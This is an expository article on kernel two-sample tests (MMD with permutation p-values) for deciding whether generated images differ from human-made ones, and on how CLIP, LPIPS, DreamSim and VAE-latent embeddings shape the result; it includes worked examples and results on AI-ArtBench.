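# How the choice of embedding changes a two-sample test of generated images: CLIP, perceptual metrics and VAE latents compared

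## What does a two-sample test on images compare?

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same probability distribution. Developers, researchers and lawyers may need to know whether a generator's images differ as a group from images that people made. Comparing individual pictures reveals little about the generator as a whole, because it can produce any number of them. The test works on numbers, so someone first has to choose an *embedding*, a fixed function that turns each image into a vector (an ordered list of numbers). Embeddings differ a good deal in what they keep of an image, so the choice affects how large a difference the test measures, and sometimes whether it finds one at all.

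Suppose a curator has 200 paintings by people and 200 generated imitations, and wants to know whether the two groups differ. Looking at them may not help much. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, cite an experiment in which people told generated art from human art with only about 58 percent accuracy. They propose a two-sample test as evidence in disputes over copyright, patents and trademarks. The test treats the human paintings as draws from one distribution of images, P, and the generated ones as draws from another, Q. The two-sample problem is to decide from the two samples whether P and Q differ. The curator will follow the method that Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed for this problem in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*.

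### From images to a p-value

The curator first runs all 400 images through the same embedding. She might use CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, DreamSim, an image distance fitted to human judgements of similarity, or the compressed code in which a latent diffusion model generates images. Each image becomes a point in the embedding space, the set of all possible vectors, and the rest of the test uses these points instead of the pixels.

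Next she needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Two identical vectors score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the squared distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. If σ is far too small, every pair of distinct paintings scores close to 0, and if it is far too large, every pair scores close to 1. Either way, the score does not separate near neighbours from distant ones. Mukherjee and Chang, like many others, use the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of vectors in the two groups combined. For 400 paintings, that means measuring 79,800 distances. Two paintings at the median distance then score about 0.61, and two paintings twice as far apart score about 0.14.

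There is no deep theory behind the heuristic, but *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) considers the resulting bandwidth a reasonable default. It calculates that the squared bandwidth is roughly twice the total variance of the vectors when the median squared distance is close to the mean. The median also doesn't depend on which group a painting came from, so shuffling the labels leaves the kernel unchanged.

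With a kernel in hand, the curator can compute the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The idea is to compare the average similarity within the two groups with the average similarity between them. Write x₁, …, x_m for the vectors of the human paintings and y₁, …, y_n for those of the generated ones. The standard unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

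The first term is the average similarity between two different human paintings, and the second is the average between two different generated ones. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a human painting and a generated one. If both groups come from one distribution, all three averages estimate the same number and the total is close to zero. It can fall below zero by chance, as Gretton and colleagues point out, because the formula leaves out the comparison of each image with itself. Those similarities would always be 1 and would raise the estimate.

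Gretton and colleagues also define the MMD equivalently in terms of functions on the embedding space. It is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, among all functions whose roughness, as measured by the kernel, stays under a fixed limit. With a Gaussian kernel, this class of functions is rich enough that the MMD of the two underlying distributions is zero only when they are equal. Statisticians call a kernel with this property *characteristic*. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic, because it misses any difference between distributions that have the same means and variances.

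Say the curator obtains 0.03. Is that large? The number alone cannot tell her, since two random halves of one collection would also give something other than exactly zero. So she generates the comparison she needs. If P and Q were equal, the labels "human" and "generated" would carry no information, and any other division of the 400 paintings into two groups of 200 would have been just as likely. There are about 10¹¹⁹ such divisions, far too many to list. She therefore shuffles the labels at random B times, recomputes the statistic each time, and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the observed one:

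$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{relabellings with a value at least as large}\}}{B+1}$$

With 500 relabellings, the number Mukherjee and Chang use, p cannot fall below 1/501, or about 0.002. A reported value of 0.002 means that none of the 500 relabellings gave a test statistic as extreme as the real labels did. It does not show how far the observed statistic lay beyond the others.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the added 1s matter. When the distributions are equal, the observed value is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so it has a 1/(B + 1) chance of being the largest. Without the 1s, the p-value would then be exactly zero. In the paper's example, an analyst who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each would get about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene differed, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.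 *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the assumptions and proofs behind the formula.

The test assumes that the images within each group are independent draws. Fifty details cropped from one canvas are not independent, and shuffling them one at a time between the groups makes chance differences look rarer than they are.

If she rejects equality whenever p is at most 0.05, she will raise a false alarm in at most 5 percent of cases where the distributions are equal. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects equality when the distributions differ, and Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee high power at a fixed sample size. To apply their argument to paintings, suppose a "generator" stores 40,000 human paintings and reprints one at random each time. Its distribution differs from that of human painting in general. Yet 200 of its outputs will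 contain no repeat about 61 percent of the time, and in those cases no statistic or embedding can distinguish them from a fresh sample of 200 human paintings. A large p-value is therefore weak evidence that the distributions are the same unless something is known about the test's power.

### Scores and tests

Researchers who build image generators mostly do not run tests. They report a score, and the commonest scores come from the same ingredients. The oldest of the three below rests on the Fréchet distance (FD), which replaces each set of vectors by a Gaussian distribution with the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and then measures how far apart the two Gaussians are. For a real set r and a generated set g the formula, which by convention gives the squared distance, is

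$$\mathrm{FD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is this quantity computed on vectors from Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) notes that the quality of FID depends on how informative those vectors are and how reasonable the Gaussian assumption is.

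The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same Inception network as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) but does not fit Gaussians to the vectors. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) defines KID as the squared MMD between Inception vectors with the cubic kernel k(x, y) = (xᵀy/d + 1)³, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Jayasumana and colleagues introduced CMMD in 2024. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) describes it as an MMD with a Gaussian kernel on CLIP vectors, so it differs from KID in both the network and the kernel.

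| Score | Embedding | Statistic | With unlimited images, zero when |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception-v3 | Fréchet distance | means and covariances agree |
| KID | Inception-v3 | MMD² with a cubic kernel | means, second moments and third moments agree |
| CMMD | CLIP | MMD² with a Gaussian kernel | the embedded distributions are equal |

The last column shows that a statistic can lose information beyond what the embedding has already lost. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives a simple example. One set of vectors follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the other is spread evenly over a cube whose sides run from −√3 to √3. The distributions have different shapes, but both have mean zero and the same covariance matrix, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero.

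A calibrated test differs from a score because it compares the result with what chance alone would produce. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, which ought to show no difference. KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images, but the FID estimate was still about 8.1 with 10,000. That 8.1 is an artefact of the sample size, and without this context a reader could easily mistake it for a real gap. Mukherjee and Chang similarly complain that nobody can say whether a difference between FIDs of 10 and 20 is meaningful.

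Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, adjusted the pixels of 512 pure noise images until their Inception vectors had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise to a human. Their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photographs held out from the same collection scored 58.6, although a lower FID is supposed to be better. Chen then ran a permutation test built on six other statistics. It found no significant difference for the real photographs (p = 0.328), but for the noise, none of 499 shuffles matched the observed value.

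FID and MMD can each be used as a score or as a test statistic. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, for example, calibrated a test based on a Fréchet distance by shuffling the labels and recomputing the distance. But a test does not replace a score in every use. They note that a rejection does not measure quality and that a failure to reject does not establish that two distributions are equivalent.

### The hypothesis concerns the vectors

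The curator set out to learn whether P equals Q. After the first step, however, she no longer had draws from P and Q. She had vectors. Write φ for the embedding, and φ(P) and φ(Q) for the distributions of vectors that result when φ acts on images from P and from Q. The null hypothesis of her test is

$$H_0:\ \varphi(P)=\varphi(Q)$$

and everything the test can establish is about this equation. Bińkowski and colleagues make the same point about KID in a different form: one can regard it as an MMD on the images themselves, with the similarity of two images defined as k(φ(x), φ(y)). On that reading the embedding is half of the kernel.

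If P = Q, then φ(P) = φ(Q) for any embedding φ, though the converse need not hold. Applying the same function to the same distribution gives the same result, so an embedding cannot create a difference that the images lack. Even an embedding that assigned vectors by some absurd rule would raise false alarms no more often than a good one, a point Mukherjee and Chang rightly stress for use in court.

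The embedding must not use the group labels, because a function that treated "human" and "generated" files differently could separate the two groups even if their images had the same distribution. The test may also detect a difference that the curator doesn't care about. If all the human paintings are scans and all the generated ones are clean digital files, the image distributions differ, and the test may reject for that reason alone.

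However, P and Q can differ even when φ(P) and φ(Q) coincide, because φ can send different images to the same vector. Mukherjee and Chang give an example, which they present as a strength. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with random noise added, so that its vectors would change little when an image got noisier. They then compared 200 clean digits with noisy versions of the same digits, where the noise was as strong as the signal. The p-values were 0.97 for the digit 1 and 1.00 for the digits 3 and 8. Using the same digits in both groups raises the p-value, so these figures somewhat exaggerate the agreement, but a network whose vectors changed strongly with noise would still have produced a visible gap. This insensitivity may suit a court in a dispute about compressed or watermarked copies, but it would be a serious problem for a curator who suspects that the generator leaves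 grain in its pictures.

In principle, an embedding that never sends two images to the same vector would avoid the problem. Mukherjee and Chang prove that such a one-to-one embedding, followed by a characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian, yields an MMD on images that is zero only if P = Q. They argue that modern embeddings come close enough to being one-to-one, because a vector of 1,024 numbers can take more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ distinct values. Some images must still share a vector, since there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, but they claim that the images anyone would count as creative works are a tiny fraction of these.

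I think collisions are the smaller worry, because two paintings with *nearly* the same vector are almost as hard to separate as two with identical vectors. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a poor embedding reduces the test's power. They compared the network's vectors with raw pixel values, which are a perfectly one-to-one embedding, by testing 4s against 9s a hundred times at a significance level of 0.01. With six digits of each kind, the test rejected in 8 percent of trials using pixels and 99 percent using the network's vectors. With ten of each, the figures were 37 and 100 percent. For 1s against 7s, which look less alike, pixels did nearly as well as the network. The network had an advantage that embeddings don't have in general, since it had learned from labelled examples to tell exactly these digits apart. But the example shows that when an embedding keeps everything, irrelevant variation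 can make the relevant difference harder to detect.

### Four real images and four generated ones

An example with four real images and four generated ones illustrates all of this and is small enough to work by hand. Each image is described by two numbers. *Subject* is 0 for a portrait and 1 for a landscape, and *texture* is 0 for a smooth surface and 1 for a grainy one.

| | Subject | Texture |
|---|---|---|
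| Real images | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Generated images | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The generator paints the right things in the right proportions, and gets the surface wrong every time.

The first embedding keeps only texture. Of the 28 distances between pairs of images, 12 are 0 and 16 are 1, so the median heuristic sets σ = 1. Two images with the same texture have similarity 1, and two with different textures have similarity e^(−1/2), about 0.607. The average similarity is 1 within each group and e^(−1/2) between the groups, so MMD² = 1 + 1 − 2e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.787.

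There are only 70 ways to divide eight images into two groups of four, so nobody needs to shuffle at random. One can list every division:

| Division of the eight images | Number of divisions | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| All smooth images in one group, all grainy in the other | 2 | 0.787 |
| Three of one texture and one of the other in each group | 32 | 0.098 |
| Two smooth and two grainy images in each group | 36 | −0.131 |

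The real labels give the largest MMD², and so does swapping the two groups, because MMD² is symmetric. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, which is the smallest possible with groups of this size. Phipson and Smyth express the same limit as 1/35 by counting only the 35 distinct values that a symmetric statistic can take.

If the embedding keeps only the subject, the pooled numbers are again four 0s and four 1s, so the same table applies, with portraits and landscapes in place of smooth and grainy. But the actual labels now put two portraits and two landscapes in each group, which is the bottom row of the table. All 70 divisions separate the subjects at least as well as this one, so p = 1. More images would not help, because the two distributions are equal in this embedding and finding no difference is the correct result.

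An embedding that keeps both numbers, texture and subject, preserves the whole description of each image. The median distance is again 1, and MMD² for the real labels is 0.501. Dividing the images into portraits and landscapes also gives 0.501, because subject varies among the eight images exactly as much as texture does. Four divisions out of 70 now reach the observed value, so p = 4/70, or about 0.057. At the usual 0.05 level, a curator testing the same eight images would reject equality on texture alone but fail to reject it on texture and subject together. If she doubled both groups and kept the same pattern, the full description would give 4 divisions out of 12,870, a p-value of about 0.0003.

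## What do CLIP, perceptual metrics and VAE latents keep and discard?

In the example with eight images, each number had a name that showed what the embedding kept. The vectors a curator would use in practice have hundreds or thousands of unlabeled entries, and the best clue to what they contain is how the network was trained. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its score on a task, so details that help with the task tend to end up in the vector, and other details tend to fade. Mukherjee and Chang chose semantic embeddings because they wanted to compare meaning rather than surface form, whereas a curator who worries about brushwork would mostly want to compare surface form.

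The test can miss a detail that the embedding keeps if the vectors barely vary in the direction that records it, because the Gaussian kernel then gives the detail very little weight. Suppose a generator shifts all its vectors by one standard deviation along a direction that carries 1 percent of the total variance. With the median heuristic, the shift lowers the typical similarity between real and generated images by only a quarter of one percent, and MMD² is about 0.003. A shift of one standard deviation along a direction that carries half the variance would give an MMD² of roughly 0.1.

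### CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe two networks that learn together, one for images and one for texts. Each network turns its input into a vector and divides the vector by its own length, so that every output has length 1. A training step takes N = 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which for vectors of length 1 is simply their dot product. Write uᵢ for the vector of image i and vᵢ for the vector of its own text. The contrastive loss is

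$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image i from the whole batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for text i. The temperature τ controls how sharply these probabilities respond to small differences in similarity. Training adjusts τ along with the other parameters but keeps it at or above 0.01. If τ is 0.01 and an image has similarity 0.30 with its own text and 0.25 with the only other text, the probability of picking the right text is 0.993.

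If two paintings both fit the caption "woman in a red hat, oil on canvas", but one is grainy and the other smooth, the loss pulls both image vectors towards the same text vector, and no term in it pushes them apart because of the grain. Recording the grain even carries a mild penalty, because the vector has a fixed length and any part of it that points in directions no caption uses lowers its similarity to the captions. If 10 percent of the squared length went to such directions, every similarity with a caption would shrink by about 5 percent. Training also crops each image at random, so one caption has to fit slightly different framings, which makes exact position less useful too.

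Captions mention more than objects. They include terms such as "watercolour" and "black and white", and the names of painters, so training on them should lead CLIP to record medium and style. They seldom give counts or distances. Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify images by choosing the best-fitting text, without further training, and it did poorly at counting objects in synthetic scenes and judging the distance to the nearest car. It was also weak on satellite images and lymph node tumours, which few internet captions describe in detail.

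Content that CLIP encodes weakly can still be recovered from its vectors. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) trained a generator to turn CLIP image vectors back into pictures, which gives some idea of what the vectors contain. One test image showed an apple with a label reading "iPod" stuck on it. CLIP matched the picture to "iPod" and gave "Granny Smith" a probability near zero, but the generator still produced apples from the same vector, so the vector contained information about the fruit that the comparison with captions didn't reveal.

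The same work rebuilt images from a growing number of principal components, the directions along which CLIP vectors vary most. The first components determined what kinds of objects a scene contained, and later ones added the objects' exact shapes. An MMD with a Gaussian kernel depends more on the early components, because they account for most of the distance between vectors.

*Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) instead generated images whose CLIP vectors were as close as possible to a target vector. For 100 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the generated images reached an average squared distance of about 0.06 in one round, compared with 1.30 for the nearest real images. People could usually identify the main objects in the original photograph from the generated images. The result is also relevant to the collisions in the previous section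 because it shows that images can have nearly the same CLIP vector as a photograph without being copies of it.

The common CLIP models take images of 224 by 224 pixels. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 21 times as many pixels, so shrinking it to fit averages away most fine detail before it reaches the network.

The test uses only CLIP's image network. When its vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two of them is ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v, so the Gaussian kernel depends only on their cosine similarity. OpenAI's released code returns image vectors before this scaling, so the analyst has to do it. Otherwise, differences in length affect the distance, although CLIP's training never compared images by length.

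### LPIPS

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) starts from a network already trained to classify photographs. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tried several, including VGG and AlexNet, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and pass the results to further layers of filters. Each layer produces a grid, with a list of numbers at each position that record how strongly each filter responded there. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns.

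To compare images x and x′, LPIPS takes these lists from several layers and scales each list to length 1. It then multiplies each filter's response by a learned weight and sums the squared differences at matching positions:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\right)\right\|^2$$

Here ŷ is the scaled list at row h and column w of layer l, that layer's grid has H by W positions, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The distance averages over positions in each layer and then sums over layers.

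Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights w to human judgements. Participants looked at a 64 by 64 pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. Each judgement took about three seconds. The distortions included blur, noise, shifts, colour changes, JPEG compression and the typical faults of 96 small networks trained by Zhang and colleagues for tasks such as removing noise. They gathered 484,000 judgements and used about 303,000 for training.

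"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric" uses small patches partly to keep meaning out of the similarity judgements. People can disagree about similarity because it depends on what they attend to. The paper's example is whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. A patch that covers a bit of sleeve or sky leaves less room for such disagreement. But the judgements don't cover composition, and they capture little of what a picture shows.

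With VGG, fitting LPIPS adjusts only 1,472 weights and leaves the network itself unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the entire network on the human judgements, but that version generalised less well to the output of real image-processing algorithms. LPIPS therefore still compares images largely by features learned for classification, with some filters weighted more heavily than others.

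**From a distance to a kernel.** LPIPS software usually returns one number for a pair of images and no vector for either. The test can still use it. For each image, collect all the weighted lists, divide those from layer l by √(HₗWₗ), and join them into one very long vector Φ(x). Then

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')=\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|^2$$

so LPIPS is already a *squared* Euclidean distance, and

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

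is the ordinary Gaussian kernel on Φ. Nobody has to store Φ, which for VGG and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 6.1 million entries. The MMD formula needs only the similarities of pairs. Under the median heuristic, σ² is the median LPIPS value.

It is easy to go wrong here, because people call LPIPS a distance and the Gaussian formula asks for a distance squared. Squaring LPIPS gives the fourth power of the Euclidean distance, and the result need not be a valid kernel. A valid kernel is *positive definite*, which guarantees that the MMD² of two distributions is never negative. To see the guarantee fail, imagine three images whose vectors Φ lie evenly spaced on a line, with an LPIPS of 0.1 between neighbours and 0.4 between the ends. One generator produces the two end images equally often, and another always produces the middle one. With 2σ² = 0.1, the mistaken kernel exp(−LPIPS²/2σ²)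 gives similarities of 0.905 between neighbours and 0.202 between the ends, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1+0.202}{2}+1-2(0.905)\approx-0.21$$

These values are exact for the two distributions, so they are not due to chance. The correct kernel gives about 0.77 for the same generators and σ. A permutation test with the mistaken kernel would still keep its false alarm rate, but two plainly different generators would score lower than two identical ones, so a test that rejects for large scores could miss the difference.

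The rewriting depends on the particular form of LPIPS. A network that took two images and directly output a dissimilarity score might match human judgments just as well, but its scores would not be guaranteed to give a valid kernel.

### DreamSim

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) sought a distance between whole images that is sensitive to properties such as pose, viewpoint and layout. These properties fall between the damaged patches used for LPIPS and broad categories such as "dog" or "beach". The researchers needed images that resembled one another in many ways at once, so they used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to generate an initial 100,000 triplets. Each triplet contained a reference image and two variations, generated from a prompt such as "An image of a" followed by a category name.

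Participants chose the variation that looked more like the reference. Fu and colleagues ran ten rounds of voting and dropped a triplet once its votes disagreed. They also discarded all answers from the roughly 20 percent of participants who failed a check with an obvious answer. They kept triplets with at least six unanimous votes, which left 20,019 triplets with an average of seven votes each, and used four fifths of these for training. They wanted to capture judgements that people make instantly and share, so the data don't cover comparisons on which people disagree.

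DreamSim joins the vectors of three existing networks: CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP) and DINO. DINO was trained on images alone to give matching outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same image. The base-size models output 512, 512 and 768 numbers respectively, so the joined vector has 1,792. DreamSim's distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two joined vectors.

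The human choices then adjust the networks. Let d₊ be the distance from the reference to the image that people chose, and d₋ the distance to the other one. The loss for a triplet is

$$L=\max\left(0,\;0.05-(d_--d_+)\right)$$

If the chosen image lies at 0.30 and the other at 0.32, the loss is 0.03 and training widens the gap between them. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. DreamSim therefore learns from the judgements which of two images is nearer, but hardly anything about how much nearer. To avoid overwriting what the networks had already learned, Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. These matrices amounted to about 0.67 percent of each model's parameters, and training them raised agreement with the human choices from 90.8 to 96.2 percent.

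All three images in a triplet came from the same prompt, so voters never judged how far apart a portrait and a landscape are. DreamSim's distance between such different images comes from what CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO had already learned, as modified by training on the same-prompt votes. The adjusted distance responds most to foreground objects, but also to colour and layout.

DreamSim's distance, D = 1 − u·v for embedding vectors u and v of length 1, is easy to turn into a kernel. It equals half of ‖u − v‖², so exp(−D/σ²) is the Gaussian kernel on those vectors. The median heuristic sets σ² to twice the median of D.

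### VAE latents

Unlike CLIP and DreamSim, which are designed for making comparisons, the latent space of Stable Diffusion is designed to save computation. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, which takes a lot of computation on full-size images. Latent diffusion, which Rombach and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes the noise from a compressed code instead and converts the finished code to pixels at the end. The codes come from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the image and a decoder reconstructs it.

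An image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each has 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion's VAE encoder turns it into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, or 16,384 in total, which is 48 times fewer. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) lists three encoder layers that each halve the grid's height and width, so each cell corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Each cell also draws on pixels outside its block, but the grid keeps the spatial arrangement of the image. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor, compresses images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels by the same factor, to 65,536 numbers.

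Writing x for the image, z for the latent and x̂ for the decoded result, the training loss has roughly this form:

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|_1+\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\hat x)+\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\right)$$

The first term is the pixel-by-pixel reconstruction error. On its own, it tends to produce blurred images, because blurring keeps the expected error low where the exact detail is uncertain. The perceptual and adversarial terms both penalise blur. The adversarial term comes from a second network that learns to tell decoded patches from real ones. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the distribution of latents loosely near a standard Gaussian, but its weight is only about one millionth, so it does little to organise the latent space.

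The VAE encoder maps each image to a narrow Gaussian and samples the latent from it. An embedding must be a fixed function, so the curator should use the mean of that Gaussian. Stable Diffusion multiplies its latents by a constant before generation. This constant cancels if the median heuristic sets the kernel bandwidth, because the bandwidth scales by the same factor.

VAE latents keep position and local colour because the decoder needs them to reconstruct the picture. *Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion v1.5's reconstructions were quite close to the originals and that all four numbers in each latent cell contributed to colour. Two matrices were enough to approximate the conversion from latent to colour, so the decoder otherwise mostly enlarges the picture. A slight colour cast over a whole painting would therefore move all 4,096 cells in much the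 same direction, and the small changes would add up to a large distance.

The loss compares each image with its own reconstruction and has no term that compares two different images. If the decoder can restore two portraits of the same sitter, the loss can be equally low whether their latents are close together or far apart.

In a crude model of a VAE latent, each cell holds 1 where a small figure stands and 0 for the background. Moving the figure to another cell changes two cells, so the squared distance from the original is 2. Removing the figure changes only one cell, so the squared distance is 1. The image without the figure is therefore closer to the original than the image with the figure moved slightly. In real latents, neighbouring cells overlap in what they describe, so a small movement adds less distance than this, but the distance still compares each cell only with the cell in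 the same place.

*Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* repeatedly decodes and re-encodes a latent until it settles. For the Stable Diffusion autoencoder, the settled latents decode to geometric patterns and textures with no recognisable subject. Tolkowsky, Meidler and Zuk (2026), in *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion*, go further and say of SDXL latents that "distances and directions there do not correspond to visual attributes". They give this as their reason for decoding the latents and embedding the resulting images with CLIP before measuring anything, but they do not support it with an experiment of their own. The claim is too strong for colour, given the simple conversion in Stable Diffusion v1.5. For subject matter, it is consistent with both the training loss and the settled patterns.

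VAE latents still contain information about an image's subject, since the decoder can reconstruct it. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) trained a CLIP-style image network on 64 by 64 by 4 grids of latent numbers without decoding them, and the network could match generated latents with text. But extracting that meaning required training another network. A Gaussian kernel on the raw latents compares two images only by the sum of squared differences between their latent numbers.

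*Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* also warns of a possible small shift between latents encoded from finished images and latents taken straight from a generator. A curator comparing Stable Diffusion output with human paintings should therefore decode the generated latents to images and run both groups through the same encoder. If she used the generator's own latents for one group and encoded the paintings for the other, the test could reject because the two sets of latents were produced differently.

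### Where the spaces overlap

The semantic, perceptual and generative spaces do not provide three independent measurements of the same images. CLIP and OpenCLIP supply 1,024 of the 1,792 numbers in DreamSim's embedding, so a difference that neither network records can enter only through DINO. Training on human choices adjusts the networks, but it starts from CLIP's existing weights.

The VAE's training loss includes LPIPS, computed only between an image and its own reconstruction. This influences which details the encoder preserves, but it does not make distances between latents behave like LPIPS. Training puts little pressure on the encoder to use any of its 16,384 numbers for details that have little effect on either the pixels or LPIPS.

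DreamSim is also connected to the VAE, because Stable Diffusion v1.4 made every image in its triplets and so passed each one through the VAE's decoder. If the decoder leaves a characteristic trace, all three images in a triplet carried it, and DreamSim could not learn from the votes whether the trace matters to people. A curator comparing human paintings with Stable Diffusion output may want to know this.

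Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) tried to predict people's ratings of objects from the generator's internal activations. Most of the predictive information came from CLIP, and different kinds of information were harder to separate at later stages of generation. This supports the view that meaning enters through the text encoder and that the autoencoder mainly handles appearance.

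Rejections in all three spaces are weaker evidence than rejections in three separate experiments, because the networks share parts and training signals. The tests also use the same sample of paintings, so an unusual sample can affect all three.

Inception-v3, another encoder often used in evaluations, is a convolutional network that Google trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. FID uses the 2,048 numbers the network produces just before its final classification step. Training rewarded the network for recording whatever separates the categories, including differences between dog breeds, but not directly for recording composition or style.

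Meta trained DINOv2, its 2023 successor to DINO, on 142 million images without labels or captions. The training rewards matching outputs for different crops of the same image and correct predictions about hidden patches, so DINOv2 is more likely than CLIP to record the shapes and parts that captions leave out.

The last two columns of the table are expectations based on how each embedding works and what its training rewards. Measurements may contradict them.

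| Embedding | Training objective | Numbers per image | Natural distance | Should respond to | May miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | Match images with their texts | 768 | Cosine | Subject, medium, named styles | Grain, exact position, counts |
| LPIPS (VGG) | Classify photographs, then weight filters by human choices on patches | About 6.1 million at 224 × 224 pixels | LPIPS, a squared Euclidean distance | Blur, noise, local texture | Shared subject when the layout differs |
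| DreamSim | Agree with human choices between whole images | 1,792 | Cosine | Foreground objects, colour, layout | Very fine grain, background detail |
| Stable Diffusion VAE | Restore the image from a compressed code | 16,384 at 512 × 512 pixels | Euclidean | Local colour, position | Shared subject when position or colour differs |
| Inception-v3 | Sort photographs into 1,000 categories | 2,048 | Euclidean | Object category | Composition, style |
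| DINOv2 (large) | Match crops of an image and predict hidden patches | 1,024 | Cosine | Objects, parts, shapes | Changes of colour or framing |

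## What happened when the same test was run in all three spaces?

Mukherjee and Chang ran the curator's test on the same pictures in a CLIP space, in DreamSim and in the latent space of a VAE. The test found a difference in all three, but for Stable Diffusion images the average MMD² was five times as large in CLIP as in the VAE space. They attribute this to how familiar each embedding is with AI-generated images, but there may be more mundane explanations in the pictures themselves.

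### Ninety tests

The images come from AI-ArtBench, a dataset that *ArtBrain* (Rammuni Silva, Lotfi and colleagues, 2024) introduced. It contains 60,000 works by people and 125,015 generated images in ten styles, including Renaissance painting and ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints). Latent Diffusion (LD), which dates from December 2021, and its better-known successor, Stable Diffusion (SD), produced the generated images.

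Mukherjee and Chang drew 250 images per style from each of the three sources, 7,500 in all. They compared sources only within a style, so human Baroque paintings met generated Baroque paintings and nothing else. Three pairs of sources, ten styles and three embeddings make 90 tests, each with a Gaussian kernel, 500 relabellings and a significance level of 0.01. These are the mean values of MMD² over the ten styles:

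| Comparison | CLIP | DreamSim | VAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human against SD | 0.235 | 0.145 | 0.047 |
| Human against LD | 0.163 | 0.107 | 0.018 |
| SD value divided by LD value | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

All 90 tests rejected equality, including those that compared the two generators with each other. Chance alone would produce about one rejection in 90 at this level. Most p-values were at the minimum of 0.002, so they cannot show which space gave the strongest evidence.

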